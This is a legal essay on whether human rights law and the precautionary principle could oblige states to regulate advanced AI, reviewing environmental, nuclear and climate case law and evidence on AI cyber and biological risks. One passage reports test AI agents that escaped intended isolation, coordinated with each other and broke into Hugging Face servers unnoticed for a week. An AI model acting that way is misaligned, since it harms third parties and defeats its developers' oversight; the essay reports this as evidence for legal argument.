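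In 2006, by contrast, a WTO panel ruling on Europe's approval of biotech products described the debate over the precautionary principle's legal status as "still ongoing". It found no authoritative decision by an international court or tribunal that recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law.

The panel's remark is now old, and a government's lawyer could not repeat it without addressing later developments. But the 2011 opinion described a trend, not yet an established rule. The 2024 opinion explained how states should carry out duties they already had under the law of the sea convention. Neither opinion declares that precaution binds all states in all fields.

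The precautionary principle may also not extend to AI. Arie Trouwborst, in a 2007 article that Druzin and colleagues cite, argued that the principle's reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". Within environmental law, he holds that states must take effective and proportionate action once there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm. He would therefore agree with Druzin and colleagues that precaution can impose duties, but his view leaves no room for a precautionary duty about AI. The WTO's Appellate Body was similarly cautious in a 1998 dispute over hormones in meat, saying that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

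Druzin and colleagues answer that the principle has already spread beyond environmental law. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health. In a case about medicines, EU judges extended precaution from the environment to health and consumer safety. These examples show that precaution is no longer purely environmental, but they don't establish all of premise 3. The WTO agreement says a member "may provisionally adopt" measures when evidence is insufficient, so it permits precaution without requiring it. The medicines ruling applies only EU law.

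Their example closest to AI is a February 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics. Parliament called for appropriate safety evaluations, in compliance with the precautionary principle, before robotics and AI technologies moved from research to the market. This was a political request to the European Commission and member states, and it did not create a legal duty.

Druzin and colleagues also argue from the purpose of environmental law. The Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns", and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 warned that humanity's power to transform its surroundings could do "incalculable harm" if used carelessly. If states protect rivers and air partly for the sake of the people who depend on them, it would be odd to take less care over a technology that might kill those people directly. This is a good reason for states to extend the principle to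 such technologies, but it doesn't show that they have done so, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration begins "In order to protect the environment".

Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Much of the evidence for it concerns the general principles of international *environmental* law, and Druzin and colleagues infer a general principle of international law without citing an authority that does the same. It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that precaution is well established in environmental law and has some acceptance in public health, and that a court could reasonably extend it to other technologies. On this version, a court might one day recognise a duty to regulate AI.

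### Precaution in human rights law

Human rights bodies began with pollution too. The European Court of Human Rights invoked the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine at Baia Mare that used cyanide. In January 2000 a dam there broke and released contaminated water. The Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) records a Hungarian estimate that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish. The Romanian government still gave the mining company new permits and let it keep storing chemicals in the same reservoir. Vasile Tătar believed the pollution had given his son Paul asthma, but the authorities dismissed his complaints.

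The court found that Romania had failed to assess the risks properly and to take suitable measures. According to ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009), the court referred twice to the precautionary principle and criticised the authorities for denying the public access to scientific studies. It ruled against Romania even though it did not accept that the evidence linked the pollution to the decline in health.

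*Tătar* shows that a state can violate human rights by neglecting a risk even when the applicant can't prove that it made anyone ill. But the case supports little beyond that, for two reasons. The court found a violation of the right to private life under Article 8, not of the right to life. And the precautionary principle wasn't needed to identify the danger, because it was already known that cyanide is poisonous and that this dam could break.

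For the right to life, Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on paragraph 62 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36 (2018) on Article 6 of the ICCPR*. There the Committee names environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development among the most serious threats to the right to life of present and future generations, and concludes that states' obligations under environmental law should "inform the contents of article 6". The paragraph ends with a list of things states should do, the last of which is to pay due regard to the precautionary approach.

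Druzin and colleagues call this an "explicit endorsement" and suggest it may be the document's most significant statement. The drafting history makes the endorsement look weaker. The UN Human Rights Committee settled the wording on 19 October 2018, according to its *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018). In the draft before them, states were only to "take due note of" precaution. One member, Mr de Frouville, found even "pay due regard to" too weak and proposed "implement" or "comply with".

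Yuval Shany, who was responsible for the draft, replied that precaution was "a controversial concept in international law" and that some states had objected to including it. De Frouville had seen no strong objections and called precaution a cornerstone of international law. Shany offered to copy the Rio wording, but warned that its reference to states' capabilities would suggest that they could fulfil the right to life gradually. The committee kept the phrase "pay due regard".

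Druzin and colleagues quote Shany, who argued at a meeting in 2016 that states must deal with the causes of threats to life because acting at the last minute is too late. From such statements, and from the rule that courts should interpret rights in a way that makes them effective, they infer that the duty includes precaution whenever a threat is large and grave but uncertain. Shany's remark supports early action, but his caution two years later suggests that he did not equate this with a general duty of precaution.

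In paragraph 62, the committee brought precaution into Article 6 by borrowing it from environmental law, which already contained the idea, rather than deriving it from the nature of life-threatening risks in general. International law on AI offers nothing comparable to borrow. In its 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights asked for precaution to protect life even without scientific certainty, but it also tied this requirement to possible damage to the environment.

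### *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*

On 30 January 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a binding judgment that Italy had violated Article 2, the right to life. Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) reports that the judges were unanimous. Forty-one individuals and five local associations had brought the case over the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, the countryside around Naples and Caserta where criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. Heri's *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (2025) puts the area's population at 2.9 million people in 90 municipalities.

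The Italian government did not appear to contest that exposure to the pollutants, which included dioxins and heavy metals, could endanger life. But it argued that nobody had proved scientifically that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness or relative's death. Heri explains that earlier environmental claims under Article 2 had repeatedly failed because of similar problems with causation.

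This time the court did not ask for that proof and began with what the authorities knew. Criminal investigations into the dumping had started by the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in parts of the region. Studies from 2004 and 2005 found higher cancer incidence and mortality in areas with illegal dumps. They did not establish a definite link with the pollution, but the court thought they raised "credible prima facie concerns" about potentially life-threatening effects. In 2011, while the evidence was still incomplete, the United States Navy issued precautionary measures for its personnel in the area.

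The judges concluded that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life. They also accepted that it was imminent, because the applicants had lived for years amid continuous, unavoidable pollution. They turned to precaution, citing *Tătar*, only after making these findings. Because the authorities had long known of the general risk, uncertainty about its precise effects on a particular applicant did not remove their duty to protect. The judges added that investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate and then use its ignorance to deny that it had ever had a duty.

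Italy therefore had to identify the polluted areas and manage any risks it found. It also had to study the effects on health, act against the dumping, and give residents the information they needed to judge the danger. The court called Italy's efforts before 2013 "fragmented at best" and found many of the later ones too slow.

This is the best precedent so far for the AI argument. It concerns the right to life, it binds Italy, and private parties caused the harm. The state was more directly involved with the source in the earlier pollution cases that Heri compares. But, as she also notes, the court was looking back at decades of inaction, and it did not have to decide how early precaution would have required Italy to act.

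### A known poison and an unproven danger

Druzin and colleagues sort uncertain risks by how far scientists agree. In one group, scientists accept that harm is possible but can't say how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues put AI's existential risk in a second group, where scientists disagree about whether there is a threat at all. In *Cannavacciuolo*, both sides accepted that the danger existed.

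Suppose there are two factories. One emits dioxin, and the villages downwind have a higher cancer rate than the national average, although doctors can't tell which cancers the dioxin caused. The other emits a compound that chemists first made last year. Some toxicologists think, based on its structure, that it will prove lethal, while others think it is harmless. Nobody has fallen ill from it so far.

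*Cannavacciuolo* covers the dioxin factory almost exactly. The villagers know that dioxin can kill and lack proof only of what it did to each of them. A court would have to go further to cover the new compound. The judges in the Italian case had already found a real and imminent risk before they mentioned precaution, so precaution did not replace the ordinary threshold. A government could argue that precaution helps a court deal with gaps in the evidence only once a danger is ascertainable, which it isn't when scientists dispute its existence.

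The court refused to let Italy rely on its own ignorance of the danger. If a state had no duty to act until it could ascertain the danger, and only the state could order the tests, a government could avoid the duty by never ordering any.

That reply best supports a duty to investigate. Testing a compound costs far less than closing a factory, and the state can use the results to decide whether it needs to do more. The reply does not show that the state must shut the factory before any results arrive. A state also cannot investigate everything that somebody fears. A court would need a threshold, and the "credible prima facie concerns" of *Cannavacciuolo* or the "plausible indications" of the 2011 seabed opinion are natural candidates. Both leave room for experts to disagree, but exclude a fear whose only support is that nobody can refute it.

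The risk of extinction from AI resembles that of the new compound but may be even harder to assess, because a laboratory can test a compound that exists, while the AI system that people fear may be years away. Smaller catastrophes are closer to the dioxin. Nobody doubts that an engineered virus or a long power cut can kill, but people dispute how much a particular AI model would add to an attacker's chances of success. The human rights authorities therefore support a precautionary duty more strongly for such disasters than for extinction, the risk on which Druzin and colleagues base their case.

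They would answer that waiting for proof makes least sense when the harm is irreversible. They quote Robert van Lierop of Vanuatu, who said on behalf of small island states at climate negotiations in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Scientists were less sure then that humans were warming the planet. This is a strong argument about what the law ought to require, and a court could well accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater. In *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo*, though, the European Court of Human Rights had good evidence that the hazard was real.

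### Costs, benefits and catastrophe

Critics of precaution object that it ignores what people lose when governments hold back a technology. John McGinnis, in a 2022 book chapter that Druzin and colleagues quote, saw "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks. He argued that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that the danger exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made a similar argument in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that rules based on exaggerated fears would limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI.

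The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, is paralysing. Every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. A government that blocks a diagnostic AI system out of caution may leave patients to die of cancers the system would have found. Those deaths matter under the right to life too, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use effective AI systems to protect that right, so a claimant can't dismiss the benefits of AI as merely commercial.

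But Sunstein accepted that precaution has "a legitimate place" when people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign a probability, an exception that some of his followers overlook. For such cases he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators keep a large margin of safety and need less evidence that the harm is probable. They should still choose the cheapest way to achieve their goals. Druzin and colleagues argue that AI's existential risk fits this exception.

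With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and a one-in-ten chance is an expected loss of 800 million. Suppose a rule would remove the risk entirely but delay medical advances that would have saved 100,000 people. The rule would lead to 92,000 more expected deaths under the first estimate and almost 800 million fewer under the second. If experts can't agree which estimate is nearer the truth, a cost-benefit calculation can't settle whether to adopt the rule.

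Principle 15 does not require such a calculation, because it refers to "cost-effective" measures, meaning those that reach a given level of safety more cheaply than the alternatives. Cost-benefit analysis also considers whether that level of safety is worth its price. The right to life does not require states to accept disproportionate burdens, but a court judging proportionality can still give lives more weight than profits.

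Sunstein's exception still doesn't prove premise 5, because he was proposing a policy for regulators, which no court has to follow. The exception is also less helpful if there are potential catastrophes on both sides. A state that restrains careful developers might leave the field to reckless ones abroad, and nobody can assign a reliable probability to that outcome either. A margin of safety against one disaster may then reduce the margin against the other, and a government can't decide which to prefer from the principle alone.

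McGinnis's advice to wait is most persuasive if knowledge will arrive in time without anyone having to demand it. Druzin and colleagues doubt this, because humanity may get only one chance to keep control of a system more capable than itself. Even if they are wrong, private companies hold much of the relevant evidence. A state that required developers to test their systems and report the results would gather the knowledge that McGinnis wants regulators to have before they act.

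## What happened when nuclear and climate dangers were brought as right-to-life claims?

The nearest precedents for a right-to-life claim about advanced AI concern nuclear technology and climate change. The nuclear claimants discussed here all lost, mostly because they could not show that the danger was close enough to them personally. Climate claimants have done better. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it upheld an order for deeper emissions cuts, but several other climate victories rest on different rights.

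### Radioactive waste in Port Hope

The claimant in the UN Human Rights Committee's *EHP v. Canada* (1982) chaired an environmental group in Port Hope, an Ontario town of 10,000. Between 1945 and 1952, the state-owned company Eldorado Nuclear dumped radioactive waste there, and residents later used some of it as building material without knowing what it was. From 1976 to 1980, the federal nuclear regulator removed waste from about 400 places. Roughly 200,000 tons remained in eight "temporary" sites, one of them about 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

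She complained in April 1980 on behalf of herself, 129 other residents and future generations. Radiation exceeded the regulator's approved levels, and she argued that it threatened lives by causing cancer and genetic defects. Canada denied that the sites were a hazard to life. It also objected that nobody had sued in Canada, where the residents could have taken action against the sites' owners. Seven of the eight sites were privately owned.

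In October 1982 the committee found that the complaint raised "serious issues" about the duty to protect life, but declared it inadmissible because the residents had not tried the Canadian courts. The claimant had argued that a lawsuit would be futile, since radiation injuries take many years to appear and are hard to prove. The committee answered that she could ask a court to order the owners to remove the waste, or to decide whether the regulator had a duty to do so.

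The committee therefore never decided whether Canada had violated the right to life. The case's main warning for AI is that people who fear a private company's product may have to sue the company in domestic courts before they can complain to the committee about the state.

### French nuclear tests

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a series of underground nuclear tests at two Pacific atolls, Mururoa and Fangataufa. Three residents of Tahiti complained to the Human Rights Committee the following month. They feared that radiation would cause cancers and contaminate fish, and that further explosions would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. They wanted the committee to ask France to postpone the tests until an independent international commission had found them safe. The committee twice declined, and France carried out six tests.

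One of the three withdrew to pursue a complaint in Strasbourg. The other two lost in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996) because the committee was not satisfied that they qualified as victims. To qualify, they had to show that the state had already harmed their enjoyment of a right, or that there was a "real threat" that it would. The committee described the claim about a catastrophic accident as "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not tell who was right.

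The European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the European Court, had already rejected a nearly identical complaint in December 1995. According to European Sources Online, the Commission considered "mere suspicion or conjecture" not enough and declined to judge the scientific reports.

*Bordes* is probably the worst precedent for a claim about extinction from AI, because disagreement among scientists counted against the people who feared catastrophe. But the committee did not find that the tests were safe. The claimants' lawyer had complained that no independent international body had investigated their effects, and France replied that it had let several scientific missions visit since 1982. In *Cannavacciuolo*, almost thirty years later, the European Court of Human Rights treated investigating a risk as part of the state's own duty. Before rejecting the complaint,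 a tribunal that followed that approach might ask what France had done to resolve the scientific disagreement.

### A power station licence

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) concerned the nuclear power station at Mühleberg, near Bern, which had operated since 1971. In 1990 its owner asked the Swiss government for an indefinite licence and permission to produce 10% more power. More than 28,000 people objected, including ten applicants who lived within four or five kilometres of the plant and argued that serious construction defects made an accident more likely than usual. The government rejected the objections in 1992 and licensed the plant for another ten years. Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court.

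The applicants wanted a court to review the plant's safety. They relied on Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing, although lawyers sometimes cite the case as a ruling on the right to life. (Article 6 of the ICCPR is the one that protects life.) By twelve votes to eight, the judges held that the European Convention's Article 6 did not apply, because the applicants had not proved that they themselves faced a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent".

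Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, asked in dissent whether residents would "first have to be irradiated" before they could go to court. He noted that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to people living close to the plant, so they evidently thought an accident was possible. He also objected that the majority required the applicants to prove the danger before they could reach the court where they wanted to prove it. That objection seems right, but residents lost on the same test in *Athanassoglou*, a later Swiss licensing case summarised by UNEP.

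*Balmer-Schafroth* would help a government defend its treatment of AI developers, because the applicants lost even though everybody agrees that a reactor can kill people. It would be less helpful to a government with no licensing system, because the Swiss authorities had obtained expert reports and answered each objection, and the applicants were asking for judicial review as well.

### Autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction

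The Human Rights Committee has been bolder outside individual cases. Even in *Bordes*, it repeated its 1984 statement that nuclear weapons, from design and testing to deployment, are "among the greatest threats to the right to life". It addressed weapons again in paragraphs 65 and 66 of General Comment 36.

Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024) point out in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* that under paragraph 65, the committee's rule on autonomous weapons, states should first establish that using the weapons would be lawful, but the rule does not ban them outright. They also note that governments have mostly discussed such weapons under the law of armed conflict. New rules made under that law would not cover police forces or private security firms in peacetime, whereas the right to life does.

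Paragraph 66 is stricter. The UN Human Rights Committee considers the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear weapons in particular, "incompatible with respect for the right to life". It tells states to refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring and using such weapons, to destroy existing stockpiles, and to protect people against accidental use. States must also negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and compensate people whose right to life has been harmed by testing.

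Nuclear-armed states have long disputed that human rights law governs nuclear weapons. In the proceedings that led to the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on these weapons, some governments argued that the ICCPR mentions neither war nor weapons and that nobody had meant it to regulate nuclear arms. The court answered that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. It concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

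These states can also point to the committee's own wording. The committee asks them to do all of this "in accordance with their international obligations", so a government can say that paragraph 66 adds nothing to the disarmament treaties it has joined.

An AI company could not rely on the objection based on the law of armed conflict, because a state regulating a company in peacetime is not conducting a war. Paragraph 66 also helps the case for AI regulation because it addresses the development of a dangerous technology as well as its use. But nuclear weapons exist to kill, so the committee did not need to weigh peaceful benefits against the danger. A general-purpose AI model is harder to condemn in advance because it has peaceful uses too.

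### *Urgenda* and the Dutch emissions target

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. On 20 December 2019 the country's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It based the order on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life.

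The Dutch government accepted that climate change was dangerous, but argued that the pace of reductions was a political choice and that one small country's emissions made little difference. The *Osman* test requires a "real and immediate risk". The judges held that "immediate" means that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, so Article 2 can cover risks that will materialise only in the longer term. They also held that the state must take suitable measures even if it is uncertain that the danger will materialise.

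To decide how much the state had to cut emissions, the court relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2007 the IPCC reported that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below two degrees. Governments had repeatedly endorsed that range at UN climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for 30% before lowering its target, and could not convince the court that the lower target was enough.

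The judges chose the bottom of the range and let the government decide how to reach it. They could therefore answer the objection that they were making policy, because they were holding the state to a minimum it had helped to agree on.

### Ten to fifteen years: *Teitiota* and *Billy*

Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific country, and sought refuge in New Zealand. He argued that rising seas were contaminating fresh water, shrinking the habitable land and causing violent disputes over what was left. New Zealand rejected his claim and deported him in September 2015. He complained to the Human Rights Committee that the deportation violated his right to life.

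The committee published its views in January 2020 and found no violation. It accepted that climate change could make it unlawful to send people back to a country like Kiribati, and that conditions there might become incompatible with a dignified life even before the sea covered it. But Teitiota's own evidence suggested that Kiribati had ten to fifteen years before it became uninhabitable. The committee reasoned that this gave Kiribati time to protect its people with international help, or relocate them if necessary. It also found no clear error or arbitrariness in how New Zealand had assessed his case. One dissenting member, Duncan Laki Muhumuza, objected that it made little sense to wait until deaths became frequent.

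In *Billy v Australia* (2022), eight Torres Strait Islanders who did not want to leave their islands complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia had done too little to limit emissions or protect the islands. Flooding had damaged family graves, and salt water had spoiled land where they grew food. Australia had promised sea walls but had taken years to build them.

The committee's majority found that Australia's delay had violated the Islanders' rights to private life, family and home, and to enjoy their culture as a minority, but not their right to life under Article 6. On the right to life, the majority again used the reasoning of *Teitiota*. The Islanders had said that their islands could become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, and the majority thought that Australia could still protect or relocate them in that time. Several members disagreed. Three of them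 wrote jointly that the majority should not have applied a strict test from a deportation case to a state's duties towards its own population.

*Billy* found no violation of the right to life, partly because the harm was ten to fifteen years away. Advocates therefore misread the ruling when they cite it as authority that a state violates the right by neglecting harm that distant.

### *KlimaSeniorinnen* and the Inter-American opinion

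In April 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, and four individual women. They argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to heatwaves, which kill older women disproportionately. The court rejected the four women's complaints because they lacked victim status, but it allowed the association's complaint to proceed and found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8.

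The applicants also relied on Article 2. The court accepted that the right to life could apply to climate change where a threat to life is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable, and close enough in time and place to the harm. It then decided the association's case under Article 8 alone, noting that the two articles impose largely similar duties in this field. So the judgment does not establish that an inadequate climate policy violates the right to life, although a later court could easily use its reasoning to reach that conclusion.

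States have little discretion over whether to pursue adequate climate goals, the court held, but a wide one over the means. When it reviews a national framework, it will consider whether the authorities have:

- set a date for reaching carbon neutrality, with a budget for remaining emissions or an equivalent measure
- set interim targets and a credible path to them
- provided evidence of whether they are meeting the targets
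- kept the targets up to date, using the best available evidence
- acted in good time, and consistently, in making and carrying out the rules

States must also take measures to adapt to warming, give the public the relevant information and consider people's views. Switzerland had missed its own target for 2020, left gaps in its legislation and set no carbon budget.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in Advisory Opinion OC-32/25, requested by Chile and Colombia and published in July 2025. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and advised that the climate emergency requires enhanced due diligence. States must assess the risks thoroughly, use the best available science, set ambitious targets, and regulate and supervise companies whose emissions contribute to the danger. The court connected these duties to several rights, including the right to life.

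The court also declared a peremptory rule, one from which no state may depart, against human conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecological balance on which life depends. An advocate for AI regulation could argue that the same reasoning covers any technology that might end human life. But the rule concerns ecosystems, and the court adopted it by only four votes to three, in an opinion that did not settle a dispute.

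| Case | Forum and date | Claim | Outcome on the right to life | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E.H.P. v Canada* | Human Rights Committee; filed 1980, decided 1982 | Radioactive waste threatened present and future residents | Not decided; inadmissible | The residents had not used the Canadian courts |
| *Bordes and Temeharo v France* | Human Rights Committee, 1996 | Nuclear tests threatened people in French Polynesia | Not decided; inadmissible | The claimants had not shown a real threat to themselves, and scientists disputed the risk of a catastrophe |
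| *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* | European Court of Human Rights, 1997 | Neighbours wanted a court to review a reactor's safety | Not decided; the claim concerned a fair hearing | The applicants had not shown a specific and imminent danger |
| *Urgenda* | Dutch Supreme Court, 2019 | The state's emissions cuts were too small | The state had to meet a 25% target | Settled science and a range that governments had endorsed |
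| *Teitiota v New Zealand* | Human Rights Committee, published 2020 | Deportation to a country threatened by the sea | No violation | Kiribati still had time to act |
| *Billy v Australia* | Human Rights Committee, 2022 | Australia failed to protect low-lying islands | No violation, though it violated other rights | Australia still had time to act |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* | European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Weak climate policy endangered older women | Not decided; violation of Article 8 | Switzerland had no adequate framework of targets |
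| OC-32/25 | Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Chile and Colombia asked about duties in the climate emergency | Enhanced due diligence to protect life and other rights; advisory only | Best available science and the risk of irreversible harm |

### How long can a state wait?

The Dutch judges in *Urgenda* accepted a long-term danger, and the committee's majority in *Billy* did not. What each state still had time to do explains much of this apparent inconsistency. A sea wall built in five years' time can still protect an island from a flood in ten. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so a country that delays its cuts makes the same temperature limit harder to reach, and the time for preventing the harm can run out long before the harm occurs.

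Suppose a claimant argues that an AI system could escape human control in ten years. A government would cite *Billy* and reply that it has ten years to legislate. The claimant would then need evidence that some step must come earlier, for example because developers cannot recall a released model or because inspectors take years to train. A forecast that the disaster is near would also help, but only if the court believed it. The claimant could also argue that people could not correct a loss of control afterwards. That is a reason to act beforehand, but it does not establish how soon the government must act.

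### Climate science and the evidence on AI

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted as fact that humans are changing the climate and that this seriously threatens people's rights now and in the future. It also accepted that states know about the danger and can act on it, that the risks will be lower if warming stays within 1.5 degrees, and that the world is not doing enough to achieve that. Claimants seeking a similar ruling on AI would have to establish a comparable finding about AI for each of these.

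Evidence that the danger exists is the hardest to replace. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses an existential threat. They cite a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, over a third of whom thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That share is too large to dismiss, but the survey measured opinion, and even researchers who think the chance is tiny could agree that AI "could" cause such a catastrophe. The IPCC, by contrast, assesses thousands of studies based on measurements, and governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings in court.

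Claimants could more easily show that governments know about the concern. Druzin and colleagues recount that Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such a speech would make it difficult for Britain to claim it had not been warned, but it would not prove that the danger is real.

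AI risk also lacks a common measure. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it, so scientists can calculate how much more the world can emit within a given warming limit, and judges can compare a state's plans with that figure. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model as one trigger for extra duties, but nobody can say how much a given limit on computation would reduce the chance of human extinction, and governments have not agreed on a target for that chance. A court that ordered a state to make AI "safe enough" would have to choose the level of safety itself, and most judges would consider that a task for parliament.

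The lack of a target matters less if the state has done nothing. In *Öneryıldız* the European Court of Human Rights found Turkey at fault without relying on any international limit for methane in rubbish tips. Parts of the *KlimaSeniorinnen* list also make sense without a carbon budget. A court could ask whether a government requires developers to test their models, checks the results, and revises its rules as the evidence changes. Claimants would therefore have a better chance against a state with no system for supervising dangerous AI than against one whose system they consider too weak.

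## Does the evidence on advanced AI meet the legal tests?

Each of the three tests depends on whether something can kill people and whether the authorities know or should know that it can. The evidence differs so much from one AI danger to another that a claimant would be unwise to plead "AI risk" in general. An attack on hospitals or power supplies, help with a biological weapon, and a loss of human control that ends in mass death need to be considered separately. In each case, the defendant is assumed to be a state that hosts a frontier AI developer. A claimant who satisfies a test has shown that the state has a duty, but would still have to show that the state breached it.

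Litigants would probably submit two reviews of the science as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mandated by governments that met at a 2023 summit, assesses research published before December 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written by a group based largely in Beijing, also covers the incidents of summer 2026.

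### A cyberattack on hospitals, water or power

A claimant doesn't need an expert to prove that people die when a hospital loses power, and so mainly has to prove that AI makes an attack that cuts the power more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. The level below, "High", already covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm".

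The claimant could also cite an attack that no human ordered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full access to one, as Katanich recounts in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

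There are no public reports of deaths from the incident, and Hugging Face doesn't run a service, such as a hospital, where a break-in could directly endanger lives. But the incident is good evidence that agents can break into a real company's systems, and that a leading developer may take days to realise what its own agents have done.

The state would answer that AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks faster and larger, as Bengio and colleagues concluded. They add that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection, and that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The World Internet Conference accepts that models have carried out multi-step attacks on test networks without active defences, but considers them unable to complete an attack alone against a well-defended target. It bases that judgement on OpenAI's July document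 about GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra. The state could also point out that OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

These answers probably don't defeat a claim under the Human Rights Committee's test. The committee already tells states to prepare for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services, and many hospitals and water companies are not well defended. The threat is reasonably foreseeable even if AI only makes an old kind of attack easier.

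The framework duty very likely applies too, at least to a model like Astra. Under *Öneryıldız*, the cause of the harm does not decide whether the duty exists. This counts against the objection the state would make, that software is dangerous only if somebody misuses it, whereas a rubbish tip full of methane is dangerous in itself. The Hugging Face attack also shows that the misuse need not come from a criminal. It is also hard for a government to call an activity harmless when the company doing it keeps the strongest version of its model from the public.

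General warnings do not trigger the operational duty. But if a security agency learned that AI agents had entered the control system of one city's waterworks, the people who drank the water would be about as easy to identify as the families living below the rubbish tip in Istanbul. The state would have to protect the waterworks at once, for example by disconnecting the control system. New legislation on AI developers would come too late to help them, so even a successful claim of this kind might not lead to the regulation that advocates want.

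### Help with a biological weapon

The chain of events is longer here. Somebody has to want the weapon, obtain the materials, make it in a laboratory and release it, and an AI model can help with only some of these steps.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because of chemical and biological risks. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but Anthropic said it could not rule this out. In June 2026 Anthropic warned in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold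 for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The best evidence for the state is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether language models helped novices with practical laboratory work. They registered their analysis plan in advance, used independent adjudicators, and describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. On the main outcome they had chosen beforehand, they found no significant difference between the novices who used the models and those who did not. A model that outperforms virologists on a written test may therefore give novices little help with laboratory work.

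Still, the trial doesn't settle the matter. The models dated from mid-2025, and the participants were novices, whereas Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned people with expertise or money. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers also couldn't detect a small change in the chance of a rare event. Suppose that among a billion users of AI, a hundred want to make a biological weapon, and that AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to about 2%, an increase a government should care about a great deal.

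Other studies have had mixed results. One found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, while earlier ones found small effects or none. Bengio and colleagues explain that better research is difficult, partly because a realistic experiment might break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Much of the relevant data is also classified. That weakens a government's complaint that the claimant's evidence is thin, since the government may hold some of the missing evidence itself.

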